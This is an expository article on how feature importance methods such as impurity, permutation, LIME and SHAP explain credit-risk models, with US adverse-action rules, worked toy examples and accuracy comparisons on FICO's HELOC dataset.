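# Feature importance rankings as explanations of credit-risk models

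## Credit scoring, the HELOC data and the duty to give reasons

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate how likely a borrower is to fail to repay. Lenders use it to evaluate applications, find new customers and manage existing accounts, according to the US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Traditional scoring models add up points, and anyone who has the points table can check the sum. Some newer ones are black-box models, whose calculations are too complex for a person to follow. Lenders often explain a black-box model by ranking its features, or inputs, by how much each one matters. The number used to rank a feature is called its feature importance, which can be global, covering all applicants, or local, covering just one.

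American borrowers may already know one global ranking, the weights of the five categories behind the score of FICO, the main US credit-scoring company. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists them as 35% for payment record, 30% for debt owed, 15% for the age of the credit history, and 10% each for recently opened credit and the variety of credit types. An applicant needs a local explanation to learn why a lender refused them in particular, which those percentages cannot show.

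### From credit report to refusal

A home-equity line of credit (HELOC) is a loan with the house as collateral. The borrower can draw on it up to a limit, much as with a credit card. According to Kurzelewski and Radzikowski's *Heloc credits*, many homeowners keep a HELOC for large expenses like education, home improvements or medical bills.

The lender obtains a report from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, and turns it into features. These include utilisation (the share of the homeowner's card limits in use), the time since the last late payment, and the number of recent inquiries (requests for new credit). A model uses the features to estimate the probability of default. Predicting default requires an exact definition, and a common one is falling at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account.

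Many scoring models do their arithmetic in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. A 5% probability means odds of 1 to 19 and log-odds of about −2.94. At 50% the log-odds are zero. Mishra (2018), in *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sets out the formula that the industry has historically relied on, logistic regression:

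log-odds of default = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is the value of one feature, and each β is a weight the lender estimates from past borrowers' records. Because the formula is a plain sum, a feature's contribution to the log-odds does not depend on the values of the other features.

The lender compares the model's output with a cut-off and refuses applicants on the wrong side of it. Choosing the cut-off is a business decision, because a looser one admits more defaulters and a stricter one turns away more people who would have repaid. Analysts often judge the model separately from the cut-off by using the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

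### The duty to give specific reasons

If a lender in the United States refuses the homeowner's application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires it to explain why. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) details this duty in Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. After a refusal or other unfavourable decision, it must send an adverse action notice that either states its specific reasons or tells the applicant how to request them.

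A lender's statement of the principal reasons cannot merely say that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of internal standards. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but says more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer.

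The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains a sample letter for lenders that use credit scoring. The letter states that the application earned too few points, then lists the reasons it scored badly "compared with other applicants", such as type of occupation or number of recent inquiries. A lender cannot choose a reason from a standard list just because it is the closest match. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

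The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy the separate duty to give reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), because a lender may refuse credit for a reason unrelated to the score. The ECOA duty remains, although the CFPB removed the test for disparate impact (disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral policy) from the ECOA regulation in a rule of 22 April 2026, as its *12 CFR Part 1002* records.

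Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines "principal reason" well. They find the best guide to the term's purpose in the legislative history of ECOA, where a main goal is to educate consumers by showing rejected applicants where their credit standing is deficient. The vague definition does little harm for a traditional model, because there is an obvious way to find the reasons.

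### Reading reasons off a scorecard

A scorecard is a traditional credit model that scores a customer by adding up points for each feature. According to Scientific Marketer (2007), a website on marketing analytics, the developer usually groups each feature's values into bands and assigns each band a number of points. Here is a made-up scorecard with three features, applied to the homeowner. More points mean less risk, and the lender requires at least 140.

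| Feature | Bands and points | Homeowner | Points earned | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | under 30%: 70; 30–59%: 50; 60% or more: 20 | 72% | 20 | 50 |
| Last late payment | never, or over 24 months ago: 80; 12–24 months ago: 55; under 12 months ago: 25 | 18 months ago | 55 | 25 |
| Inquiries in the last six months | 0–1: 45; 2–3: 30; 4 or more: 15 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | best possible: 195 | | 90 | 105 |

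The reasons come from subtraction. Utilisation cost the homeowner 50 points, inquiries 30 and the late payment 25, so the notice lists them in that order. The three losses add up to exactly 105, the whole distance between this application and a perfect one. (The official commentary suggests measuring the losses from average applicants instead of from the best band, which can change the order.)

Points are rescaled log-odds. Suppose the lender sets the scale so that 140 points correspond to a 5% probability of default and every 20 points lost doubles the odds of default. The homeowner is 50 points short of 140, which multiplies the odds by 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The odds rise from 1/19 to roughly 0.30, a probability of default of about 23%.

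The same reading works for some modern models. Chen and colleagues built one in which each feature contributes points of risk, so a higher number here is worse. One feature is an external risk estimate, a summary score similar to a FICO score. An applicant whose estimate is below 81 gets 0.768 points, plus 0.595 if it is below 76, 0.748 if it is below 71 and 0.782 if it is below 64. Everyone with a recorded value also gets −1.094. An estimate of 33 therefore yields 1.799 points and an estimate of 85 yields −1.094, which anyone can check by adding the points. The model combines the points into scores for groups of related features, then combines those scores into the final risk.

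Mishra warns that even in a logistic regression, the weights may be an imperfect measure of each feature's importance when features are correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, the estimation can divide the weight between them in different ways with little effect on the predictions. Subtraction still correctly shows how the scorecard treated the homeowner's file, but it is a poorer guide to which facts about borrowers predict default.

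### Why the subtraction fails for a black box

A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of if–then questions. A random forest trains many trees on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote, while boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) trained a forest of 140 trees. A person can follow any one tree for a given applicant, but Davis and colleagues consider it intractable to analyse all 140 at once.

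Even a single branch can make the subtraction fail. Suppose one tree in a boosted model adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default when utilisation is at least 60% and there are four or more inquiries, and adds nothing otherwise. The homeowner meets both conditions. Lowering utilisation to 20% would remove the 0.8, and so would reducing the inquiries to one. Subtraction therefore attributes 0.8 to each feature, for a total of 1.6, twice the real effect.

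One could instead start from an applicant with a clean file and worsen the features one at a time. The first change then has no effect and the second changes the output by 0.8, so the order of the changes determines which feature is held responsible. The model's output is definite at every step, but the model has no points table with a separate entry for each feature, and any method that produces one needs a rule for dividing the shared 0.8.

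Neural networks raise a similar difficulty. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Davis and colleagues note that a network with a single unit and the right function is just logistic regression. With several layers, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so a feature can matter a great deal for one applicant and hardly at all for another. This can happen even in small networks. The best network in Mishra's tests had hidden layers of only three, two and two units, but Mishra still could not work out each feature's contribution directly from the weights.

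### FICO's challenge and its data

FICO saw this as an obstacle to selling machine learning to lenders. Its research team found that machine learning produced highly predictive scoring models very efficiently, but that the models were increasingly opaque, a problem most acute in consumer lending because of adverse action notices. On 7 December 2017 the company announced the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, with Google and five universities as partners. Quartz reported in *FICO is running a competition with Google* that FICO argued financial institutions could not adopt these algorithms without explanations, because the algorithms would not meet regulatory requirements. FICO (2018) also mentioned human scrutiny and customer expectations in its press release on the contest. According to the brief, which Feurer (2023) reproduces in *FICO-HELOC-cleaned*, teams were to build models that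 were both highly accurate and explainable, using a real financial dataset that FICO would supply.

That dataset is the HELOC data, anonymised records of credit lines that homeowners had requested, from $5,000 to $150,000. According to Mishra, who worked with FICO staff, it covers 10,459 borrowers who received a line of credit between March 2000 and March 2002, and in March 2003 FICO checked how they had done. The outcome to predict is whether a borrower fell 90 days or more behind at least once in the 24 months after opening the account. By that test, 5,459 records are bad and 5,000 are good. Default is far rarer in ordinary lending, and Davis and colleagues attribute the near-even split to resampling.

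Everyone in the HELOC data received credit, so the data contain no refusals. When a researcher uses the data to "explain a refusal", the refusal comes from the researcher's own model.

There are 23 features, all from credit bureau records. One is the external risk estimate, which FICO computed from all the bureau's information. The others cover:

- the age of the borrower's accounts and how many there are;
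- late payments: how many, how serious and how recent;
- inquiries, and the time since the last one;
- debt still owed, including the share of card limits in use.

The HELOC data lacks income, employment and the value of the house, although a real lender could refuse credit because of any of them. It also has other defects, including 588 records with no usable values.

NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* reports that a team from IBM Research won the contest and a New York University team came second. Chen and colleagues, most of whose work came out of Duke University, received a separate FICO Recognition Award for the additive model described above. According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the goal was to build a complicated black box and then explain it, but Chen and colleagues submitted a fully interpretable model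 instead. A later comparison by Davis and colleagues gives that choice some support on these data. Their best neural network reached an AUC of 0.814 and the additive model 0.810, a gap smaller than the standard error of either figure. A lender with thousands of features might see a bigger difference.

### Three audiences

FICO scored the winning entry on how useful its explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but could not see the model's prediction, and on how long that person took to go through them. This is a reasonable test of explanations meant for data scientists, but not necessarily of those meant for refused applicants. Davis and colleagues argue that an explanation one party can interpret may mean little to another. The interested parties they list fall into three audiences: the applicant, the lender's staff and the supervisor.

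The applicant wants to know why the lender refused and, usually, what would change its decision. Barocas and colleagues stress that these are separate questions. A principal reason justifies the decision ("Income insufficient for amount of credit requested"), whereas advice has to be more exact and say how much more income would have been enough. In the scorecard example, the homeowner could reach 140 points by getting utilisation below 30%, but waiting for the inquiries to drop off the record would add only 30 points, which is too few. The notice would list both utilisation and inquiries as reasons without showing this difference. Separate messages can also conflict. Chen and colleagues describe a consumer whom a credit agency praises for low credit use while warning them that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky, which leaves it unclear whether they should borrow more or less.

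The lender's staff need to know whether the model works sensibly. A loan officer may want to see the reasons for one prediction, or to compare the applicant with a few similar past borrowers. The model's developers care more about the relationships in it, such as whether a longer credit history lowers the predicted risk, as expected. Before the model goes into use, they also need to check that it doesn't rely on an error in the data.

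Supervisors, the public bodies that oversee lenders, are less interested in individual applicants. They want to know whether the model treats groups fairly and how it would behave in extreme conditions, such as a sharp downturn. Someone also has to check that the notices give the real reasons, and a plausible list helps with that only if it matches the model's calculation.

A lender with a black-box model can give all three the same list of features, ranked by importance. What can each of them learn from it?

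## How feature importance is calculated

Lenders can calculate feature importance in several ways, and different methods can rank the same model's features in different orders. The differences are easy to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a model has two features, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no: high card utilisation (U) and delinquency (D), meaning a missed payment on record. It computes

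log-odds of default = −4 + U + 2D + 2UD

The last term is an interaction, which adds 2 only when an applicant has both problems. The −4 is the same for everyone and has no effect on any ranking, so the arithmetic below leaves it out. The lender has 100 applicants:

| Utilisation | Delinquency | Applicants | Log-odds added | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 60 | 0 | 1.8% |
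| High | No | 10 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Low | Yes | 10 | 2 | 11.9% |
| High | Yes | 20 | 5 | 73.1% |

An applicant with both high utilisation and a delinquency scores 5 points higher than one with neither. The share due to utilisation depends on how it is measured. Adding each problem alone to a clean record raises the score by 1 point for utilisation and 2 for delinquency, which leaves 2 of the 5 points unexplained. Removing each problem from a record with both lowers the score by 3 points for utilisation and 4 for delinquency, which adds up to 2 points too many.

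### Importance inside the trees

The cheapest measure is a by-product of training. A decision tree grows by choosing, at each step, the split that makes the resulting groups least mixed. Impurity is a number for how mixed a group is. For a yes/no outcome it is often 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of defaulters, and for a numerical outcome it is the variance. A feature's impurity importance is the total reduction from all the splits that use it:

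importance of feature j = Σ (n/N) × [i(group) − (n₁/n) × i(subgroup 1) − (n₂/n) × i(subgroup 2)]

Here i is impurity, N is the number of applicants in the data, n is the number reaching the split, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers sent down each branch. In a forest, the software averages the result over the trees.

The log-odds in the table have a variance of 3.81. A single tree fitted to them splits on delinquency first, because that removes 3.12 of the variance, whereas splitting on utilisation first would remove only 2.40. Splitting both halves on utilisation then removes the remaining 0.69. Delinquency gets an importance of 3.12 and utilisation 0.69, partly because utilisation came second. In the opposite order, utilisation would have had 2.40 and delinquency 1.41.

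Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, describe three measures of feature importance in XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Gain is the improvement from a feature's splits, cover reflects how many training records those splits affect, and frequency counts the splits. Frequency would rank utilisation first in this tree, which splits on it twice and on delinquency once. They object that none of the three shows whether a higher value makes default more or less likely, or how the features interact. Split-based importance is also biased towards features with many possible split points, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) note in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. A utilisation percentage offers far more places to split than a yes/no flag, so it has more chances to look useful by luck.

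Impurity importance describes how much a feature helped the algorithm sort its training data. It is a global measure and applies only to tree-based models.

### Shuffling a feature, or training without it

Permutation importance works for any model. The analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one feature's values among the applicants, runs the same model again and records how much the error rises:

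permutation importance of j = average loss with feature j shuffled − average loss with the real data

The loss can be any measure of error, and many analysts use the fall in AUC instead. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the loss be the squared difference between the model's output and the true log-odds, and suppose the small model starts with no error. Shuffling utilisation gives each applicant a 30% chance of a "high" value, regardless of their real value. A wrong value changes the output by 1 for applicants without a delinquency and by 3 for those with one. The average squared error is 1.78. Shuffling delinquency instead gives an average of 3.72.

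These figures describe how much the existing model's accuracy depends on each feature. They don't tell the lender how well it could manage without the feature, because a new model might make up the loss from the others. For that, the analyst must drop the feature and retrain:

drop-and-retrain importance of j = average loss of a new model trained without j − average loss of the original model

A new model trained without utilisation can at best predict the average log-odds for applicants with a delinquency and the average for those without, which gives an error of 0.69. Without delinquency, the error is 1.41. Both errors are well below the permutation results because high utilisation and delinquency often occur together, so a model can partly infer one from the other. Apart from the need to train a model for every feature, the drawback is that this method measures new models rather than the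 one that refused applicants.

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) compare both measures with the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all models that predict about equally well. If that range is wide, a high importance in the lender's model may reflect which of these models the lender happened to train.

### LIME

The measures so far are global. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's outputs near one applicant. Its inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted to help people decide whether to trust a single prediction, and by inspecting several, whether to trust the model. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

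Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + penalty for complexity

where f is the black box, each z is an artificial applicant, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the real one. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, set out the steps for tabular data such as credit records:

1. Generate artificial applicants by drawing each feature from a normal distribution fitted to the data, independently of the other features.
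2. Weight them by their closeness to the real applicant.
3. Run the black box on them and record its outputs.
4. Put the features on a common scale and select a few of them.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The coefficients are the explanation.

The small model has only four possible records. Suppose the record being explained, that of the applicant with both problems, has a weight of 1, the two records that differ from it in one feature have 0.5 each, and the clean record has 0.1. Without the penalties, the best-fitting line has a slope of 2.6 for utilisation and 3.6 for delinquency. These add up to 6.2, although the gap being explained is 5. The slopes depend on the weights. Equal weights give 2 and 3, and as the clean record's weight approaches zero, the slopes approach 3 and 4.

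A LIME coefficient estimates how the model's output responds to a feature in the applicant's neighbourhood, and the analyst decides how big that neighbourhood is. With many features, the neighbourhood becomes less meaningful because all the artificial applicants end up at roughly the same distance from the real one. When Visani and colleagues ran LIME on a credit model with 100 features, it gave almost all of them similar, low importance.

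### SHAP

SHAP addresses how to divide credit among features when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took the solution from game theory, using Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a joint payoff among players who earn more together than apart. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

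Two features can be added in two orders. If utilisation comes first, it adds 1 and delinquency then adds 4. If delinquency comes first, it adds 2 and utilisation then adds 3. Utilisation's average is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and delinquency's is (4 + 2)/2 = 3. These shares add up to 5, and each feature receives half of the interaction.

For any number of features M, the formula is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

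The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. The 23 features of the HELOC data have about 8.4 million subsets, so software usually samples some of them or, for tree models, uses a shortcut based on the trees' structure.

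Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that a LIME-style regression returns the same values with a particular choice of weights. LIME's usual weights are different, so its slopes need not add up to the model's output.

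For a plain logistic regression with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the average, βⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ). This is the same subtraction used for scorecards, with the average applicant as the baseline. The two methods give different results only when the model has interactions or the software fills in absent features in some other way.

### What an absent feature means

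The calculation above treated an absent feature as having the value it has in a clean record. Most models cannot run with a blank, so every SHAP calculation needs some rule of this kind. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three standard ones:

- **From the whole population.** Keep the applicant's known features and draw the absent ones from all applicants, ignoring any connection with the known ones.
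- **From similar applicants.** Draw the absent features only from applicants who share the known ones.
- **From one reference applicant.** Copy the absent features from a single chosen record.

With the whole population as the baseline, the average output is 1.3 when neither feature is known. If only the high utilisation is known, the software draws delinquency values from all 100 applicants, 30 of whom have a delinquency, and the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2. If only the delinquency is known, the average is 2.9. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added gives 1.5 for utilisation and 2.2 for delinquency, which sum to the 3.7 difference between this applicant's output and the average.

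When we average over similar applicants, knowing only that utilisation is high restricts the average to the 30 applicants with high utilisation. Twenty of them have a delinquency, so the average is 3.67. Knowing only about the delinquency gives an average of 4. The shares become 1.68 for utilisation and 2.02 for the delinquency, which are much closer together because each feature now also gets credit for its correlation with the other.

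*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that the population result is the average of the single-reference results. Here, the 60 clean references give shares of 2 for utilisation and 3 for delinquency. The ten with only high utilisation give 0 and 4, the ten with only delinquency give 3 and 0, and the 20 with both give 0 and 0. Averaging over all 100 gives the population result of 1.5 and 2.2. A lender can therefore change the leading reason for a refusal by choosing which reference to use, or whether to average over all of them.

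Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using values from similar applicants to fill in missing inputs, but approximated it using values from the whole population, which is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is right and the definition wrong. Their example is a model that copies its first input and ignores its second, on data where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Filling in missing inputs from similar applicants credits each input with 0.25, even though the model never uses the second. Filling them in from the whole population credits the first input with 0.5 and the second with 0.

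Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between population-based and similar-case rankings depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features both ways. They then set the top features to their average values, one after another. Following the population-based ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster. In a second test, they tried to find the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response in cancer data. The similar-case ranking recovered more of these genes.

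As Chen, Janizek and colleagues more or less acknowledge, the loan result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the population-based values are exactly the changes that come from setting features to their averages. But similar-applicant filling can give importance to a factor that the lender never scored, and lenders are not allowed to cite such a factor in an adverse action notice. That seems a good reason to prefer population or reference filling for notices.

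The result also depends on whether outputs are averaged as log-odds or as probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, take two equally likely outputs with log-odds of 0 and 4. The average log-odds is 2, but averaging the probabilities and converting the result to log-odds gives 1.05.

### From one applicant to a global ranking

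SHAP values are local. To get a global ranking, analysts usually drop the minus signs and average over applicants:

global importance of j = average of |φⱼ|

Measured against a clean reference, the 10 applicants with only high utilisation have a utilisation value of 1 and the 20 with both problems have a value of 2, so the average over all 100 applicants is 0.5 for utilisation. The average for delinquency is 0.8.

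Without the absolute values, the risk-raising and risk-lowering effects could cancel out; in a linear model with population filling they cancel exactly. With them, the global number no longer shows direction. It also gives more weight to common features than to rare ones. Suppose a bankruptcy flag added 5 to the log-odds of one applicant in 100 and nothing to anyone else's. Its global importance would be 0.05, a tenth of utilisation's, although it would be the main reason for that one person's refusal. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that a feature can have a global value of zero even when the model uses it.

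### The same delinquency in two columns

Now suppose the lender's data records delinquency twice, in two identical columns D₁ and D₂, and that the model divides the weight equally between them:

log-odds added = U + D₁ + D₂ + UD₁ + UD₂

Every applicant gets the same score as before. But SHAP with the clean reference now gives each delinquency column 1.5, so utilisation, still at 2, moves from second place to first. Utilisation also moves to first in the global ranking, with 0.5 compared with 0.4 for each delinquency column.

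| Measure | Utilisation, before | Delinquency, before | Utilisation, after | Each delinquency column, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity, one tree | 0.69 | 3.12 | 0.69 | 3.12 and 0 |
| Permutation | 1.78 | 3.72 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Drop and retrain | 0.69 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 0 |
| SHAP, clean reference | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| SHAP, whole population | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| SHAP, similar applicants | 1.68 | 2.02 | 1.46 | 1.12 |

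Retraining gives the most extreme result. Dropping either delinquency column produces zero loss, because the retrained model can use the same information from the other. A lender that deleted both columns because each scored zero would lose 1.41. Sudjianto and Burakov prove a general version of this for information about default. They show that each of two duplicate indicators adds nothing once the other is known, however informative the delinquency is, while averaging over orders assigns half of that information to each.

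Halving a column's weight cuts its permutation importance to a quarter, because it halves the error from shuffling the column and the loss squares that error. The single tree uses only one of the two equally good columns, so that column receives all the importance.

Under similar-applicant filling, the extra column also lowers utilisation's share from 1.68 to 1.46. With three columns, some record of delinquency comes before utilisation in two orders in three, up from one in two, and utilisation adds less when it comes after one. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive this effect in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* and conclude that the mathematics does not determine which features count as separate players, so someone has to decide.

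The equal division of weight was also arbitrary. A model that put all the weight on D₁ would give each real applicant the same score as the equally weighted model, but SHAP with the clean reference would assign 3 to D₁ and 0 to D₂. The permutation importance of D₁ could be anything from 0 to 3.72, depending on its share of the weight. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici recommend reporting this range.

Developers can usually spot and delete exact copies, but partial overlap, like that among the HELOC data's several late-payment features, is harder to avoid. One remedy is to treat related columns as a single block, as Sudjianto and Burakov do. With both delinquency columns in one block, the SHAP values return to 2 and 3. Adding up the columns' separate values afterwards does not always give the block's value. In the similar-applicant row, the two columns total 2.24, but the block would get 2.02.

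### Impossible credit records

Shuffling one delinquency column but not its duplicate produces, on average, 42 records out of 100 with a delinquency in one column and none in the other. No actual applicant has such a record, yet the permutation result of 0.93 comes entirely from the model's outputs for these records.

Shuffling ordinary credit features can create impossible records too. An applicant who owes $7,200 on a $10,000 limit has a utilisation of 72%. Replacing that figure with another applicant's 20% makes the three numbers inconsistent. Shuffling can also produce a file whose average account age is greater than the age of its oldest account. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) distinguishes physically impossible combinations, such as a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic, from logically impossible ones, such as a graduation before birth. Population filling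 in SHAP and independent sampling in LIME also create such records.

A black box still returns an output for an impossible record, but its training data doesn't constrain that output. Hooker and Mentch tested how this affects importance rankings, using simulated data with ten features and known weights. Five of the features had equal weights, so they should have tied, and they did when all ten features were independent. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, permutation importance ranked them above the other three in random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a larger weight. Linear regressions kept the correct order, because a straight line extends sensibly beyond the data. The forests grouped records that had a high value for one correlated feature and a low value for the other with quite different cases, so shuffling changed the output more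 than it should have.

The errors can be very large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a regression with interactions to Boston house prices. For a house worth 8.8 on the dataset's scale, which the model priced at 6.0, SHAP attributed 448 to the property tax rate. To calculate this, the software averaged over made-up houses with predicted prices as low as −1,000. A random forest and a neural network fitted to the same data were much less affected, so the size of the errors depends on the model as well as on the correlations.

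Borgonovo and colleagues suggest shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. In their tests, this kept the artificial records close to the real ones. But the score then measures only the information that no other feature supplies, which is often less than the model's reliance on the feature. In the two-column model, D₂ predicts D₁ perfectly, so there is nothing to shuffle and both columns score zero, as they did with retraining.

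In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) avoid artificial records by averaging the model's outputs for real people who resemble the applicant on the known features. The analyst must define resemblance, and the method can attribute importance to a feature that the model never uses. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two ways of filling in features a catch-22. I think that is right for strongly correlated features, and grouping them into blocks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

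### Prediction and cause

None of these measures is meant to show that a feature causes default. In the small model, deleting the delinquency from the record of an applicant with both problems lowers the log-odds by 4, because the model's inputs do cause its output. Janzing and colleagues distinguish this from cause and effect outside the computer. Deleting the entry would not make the borrower any more able to pay. Someone who loses a job may run up card balances, miss payments and apply for new credit, and all three would then predict default even if the job loss caused both them and the default.

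A credit-risk model's features can include results of default. In *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management*, Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues (2021) trained several models on LendingClub loans and explained them with LIME and SHAP. Their XGBoost model classified 99.7% of the test loans correctly. For one loan that the model predicted would be repaid, LIME listed the absence of "recoveries" among the reasons. Recoveries are money collected after the lender has written a loan off, so they exist only once a borrower has failed to pay. LIME may well have described the model accurately, but a lender could not use that model to assess a new applicant, who has no recoveries yet.

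To find out whether high utilisation causes default, a lender would need to see what happens when utilisation changes for reasons unrelated to the borrower's finances, for example after the lender raises the credit limits of randomly chosen customers. Ordinary records of borrowing and default do not contain that comparison, and reshuffling them or averaging over more feature orders will not produce it.

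## Experiments on the HELOC data

The HELOC data became a standard test for explanations of credit models after FICO's challenge, and researchers still use it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of such testing in finance. Most of the main experiments date from 2021 to 2023, so their models are older than those a lender could train today, but the dataset has not changed.

### How accurate the models were

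Chen and colleagues (2021) and Davis and colleagues (2023) each trained many kinds of model on the data and compared their accuracy. Both teams used cross-validation, with ten folds in 2021 and five in 2023, so they always tested a model on borrowers it had not seen in training. Accuracy is the share of borrowers for whom the model correctly predicted whether they would fall 90 days behind. Predicting that every borrower would fall that far behind would give an accuracy of about 52%.

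| Model | Accuracy, Davis and colleagues | AUC, Davis and colleagues | Accuracy, Chen and colleagues | AUC, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 70.71% | 0.706 | – | – |
| Two rules | 70.92% | 0.706 | – | – |
| Small decision tree | 72.28% | 0.742 | – | – |
| Logistic regression | – | – | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Layered additive model | 74.12% | 0.810 | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Random forest | 73.77% | 0.798 | 69.7% | 0.757 |
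| XGBoost | – | – | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Best neural network | 74.75% | 0.814 | 73.1% | 0.800 |

The single rule predicts default whenever the external risk estimate, the summary score among the 23 features, is below 72. The neural network is four percentage points more accurate than this rule, a difference of about 80 of the 1,973 borrowers in each test set. It is only 0.63 points more accurate than the layered additive model, a difference of about 12 borrowers, which is less than the standard error of either model's accuracy.

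The rules do much worse on AUC than on accuracy because a single rule sorts borrowers into two groups and cannot rank those within a group. A lender that wants to tighten or loosen its cut-off can adjust only the number 72 in the rule.

How the teams prepared the data mattered at least as much as the type of model. The table's figures from Chen and colleagues are for features cut into bands, as on a scorecard. With the original values, the same neural network had an AUC of 0.750 rather than 0.800, and logistic regression had 0.771 rather than 0.801. The two teams' random forests differ by 0.041 in AUC, ten times the network's lead over the additive model in the later study. Comparisons like this partly reflect how much care each team took over each model.

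Other simple models had similar accuracy. A tutorial for IBM's explanation toolkit, AI Explainability 360, includes a rule with only two features. It predicts default if the risk estimate is 72 or less, or 75 or less for borrowers with no more than 17 accounts in good standing. The rule was right for 69.7% of test borrowers. A logistic regression built from 36 simple terms reached 72.6%, which was higher than the tutorial's neural network. *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification* (Steland, 2026) reports 72.2% on new records for a rule that varies the cut-off on the risk score with the loan amount. But the 23 published features do not include a loan amount, so it is unclear which column the rule uses.

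### Whether a lender needs the black box

Chen, Rudin and colleagues conclude that black-box models may be unnecessary for assessing credit risk. Lenders explain such models with a separate calculation made after the fact, which can differ from what the model did. A model that people can read directly avoids this problem. On the HELOC data, their readable model predicted no less accurately than black-box models, contrary to the usual objection. Accuracy also did not suffer when the team required the predicted risk to move in the expected direction, for example never to rise as a borrower's credit history gets longer.

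The accuracy figures support this for the HELOC data. In the later study, even the differences between the two best models' error rates nearly cancel out. The neural network wrongly flagged 28.3% of borrowers who repaid, compared with 30.3% for the additive model, but missed slightly more defaulters, 22.4% compared with 21.8%.

Even with a readable model, someone must choose which reasons to give an applicant. Chen and colleagues pick the two groups of features that contribute most to the applicant's risk, then the two largest factors in each group. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the leading groups were late payments (1.973 points) and account age (1.947 points). The two factors from the second group were an average account age of 48 months or less and one of 69 months or less. The applicant would in effect read the same reason twice, and a different selection rule would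 have left room for another. Unlike with a black box, anyone can see this happening.

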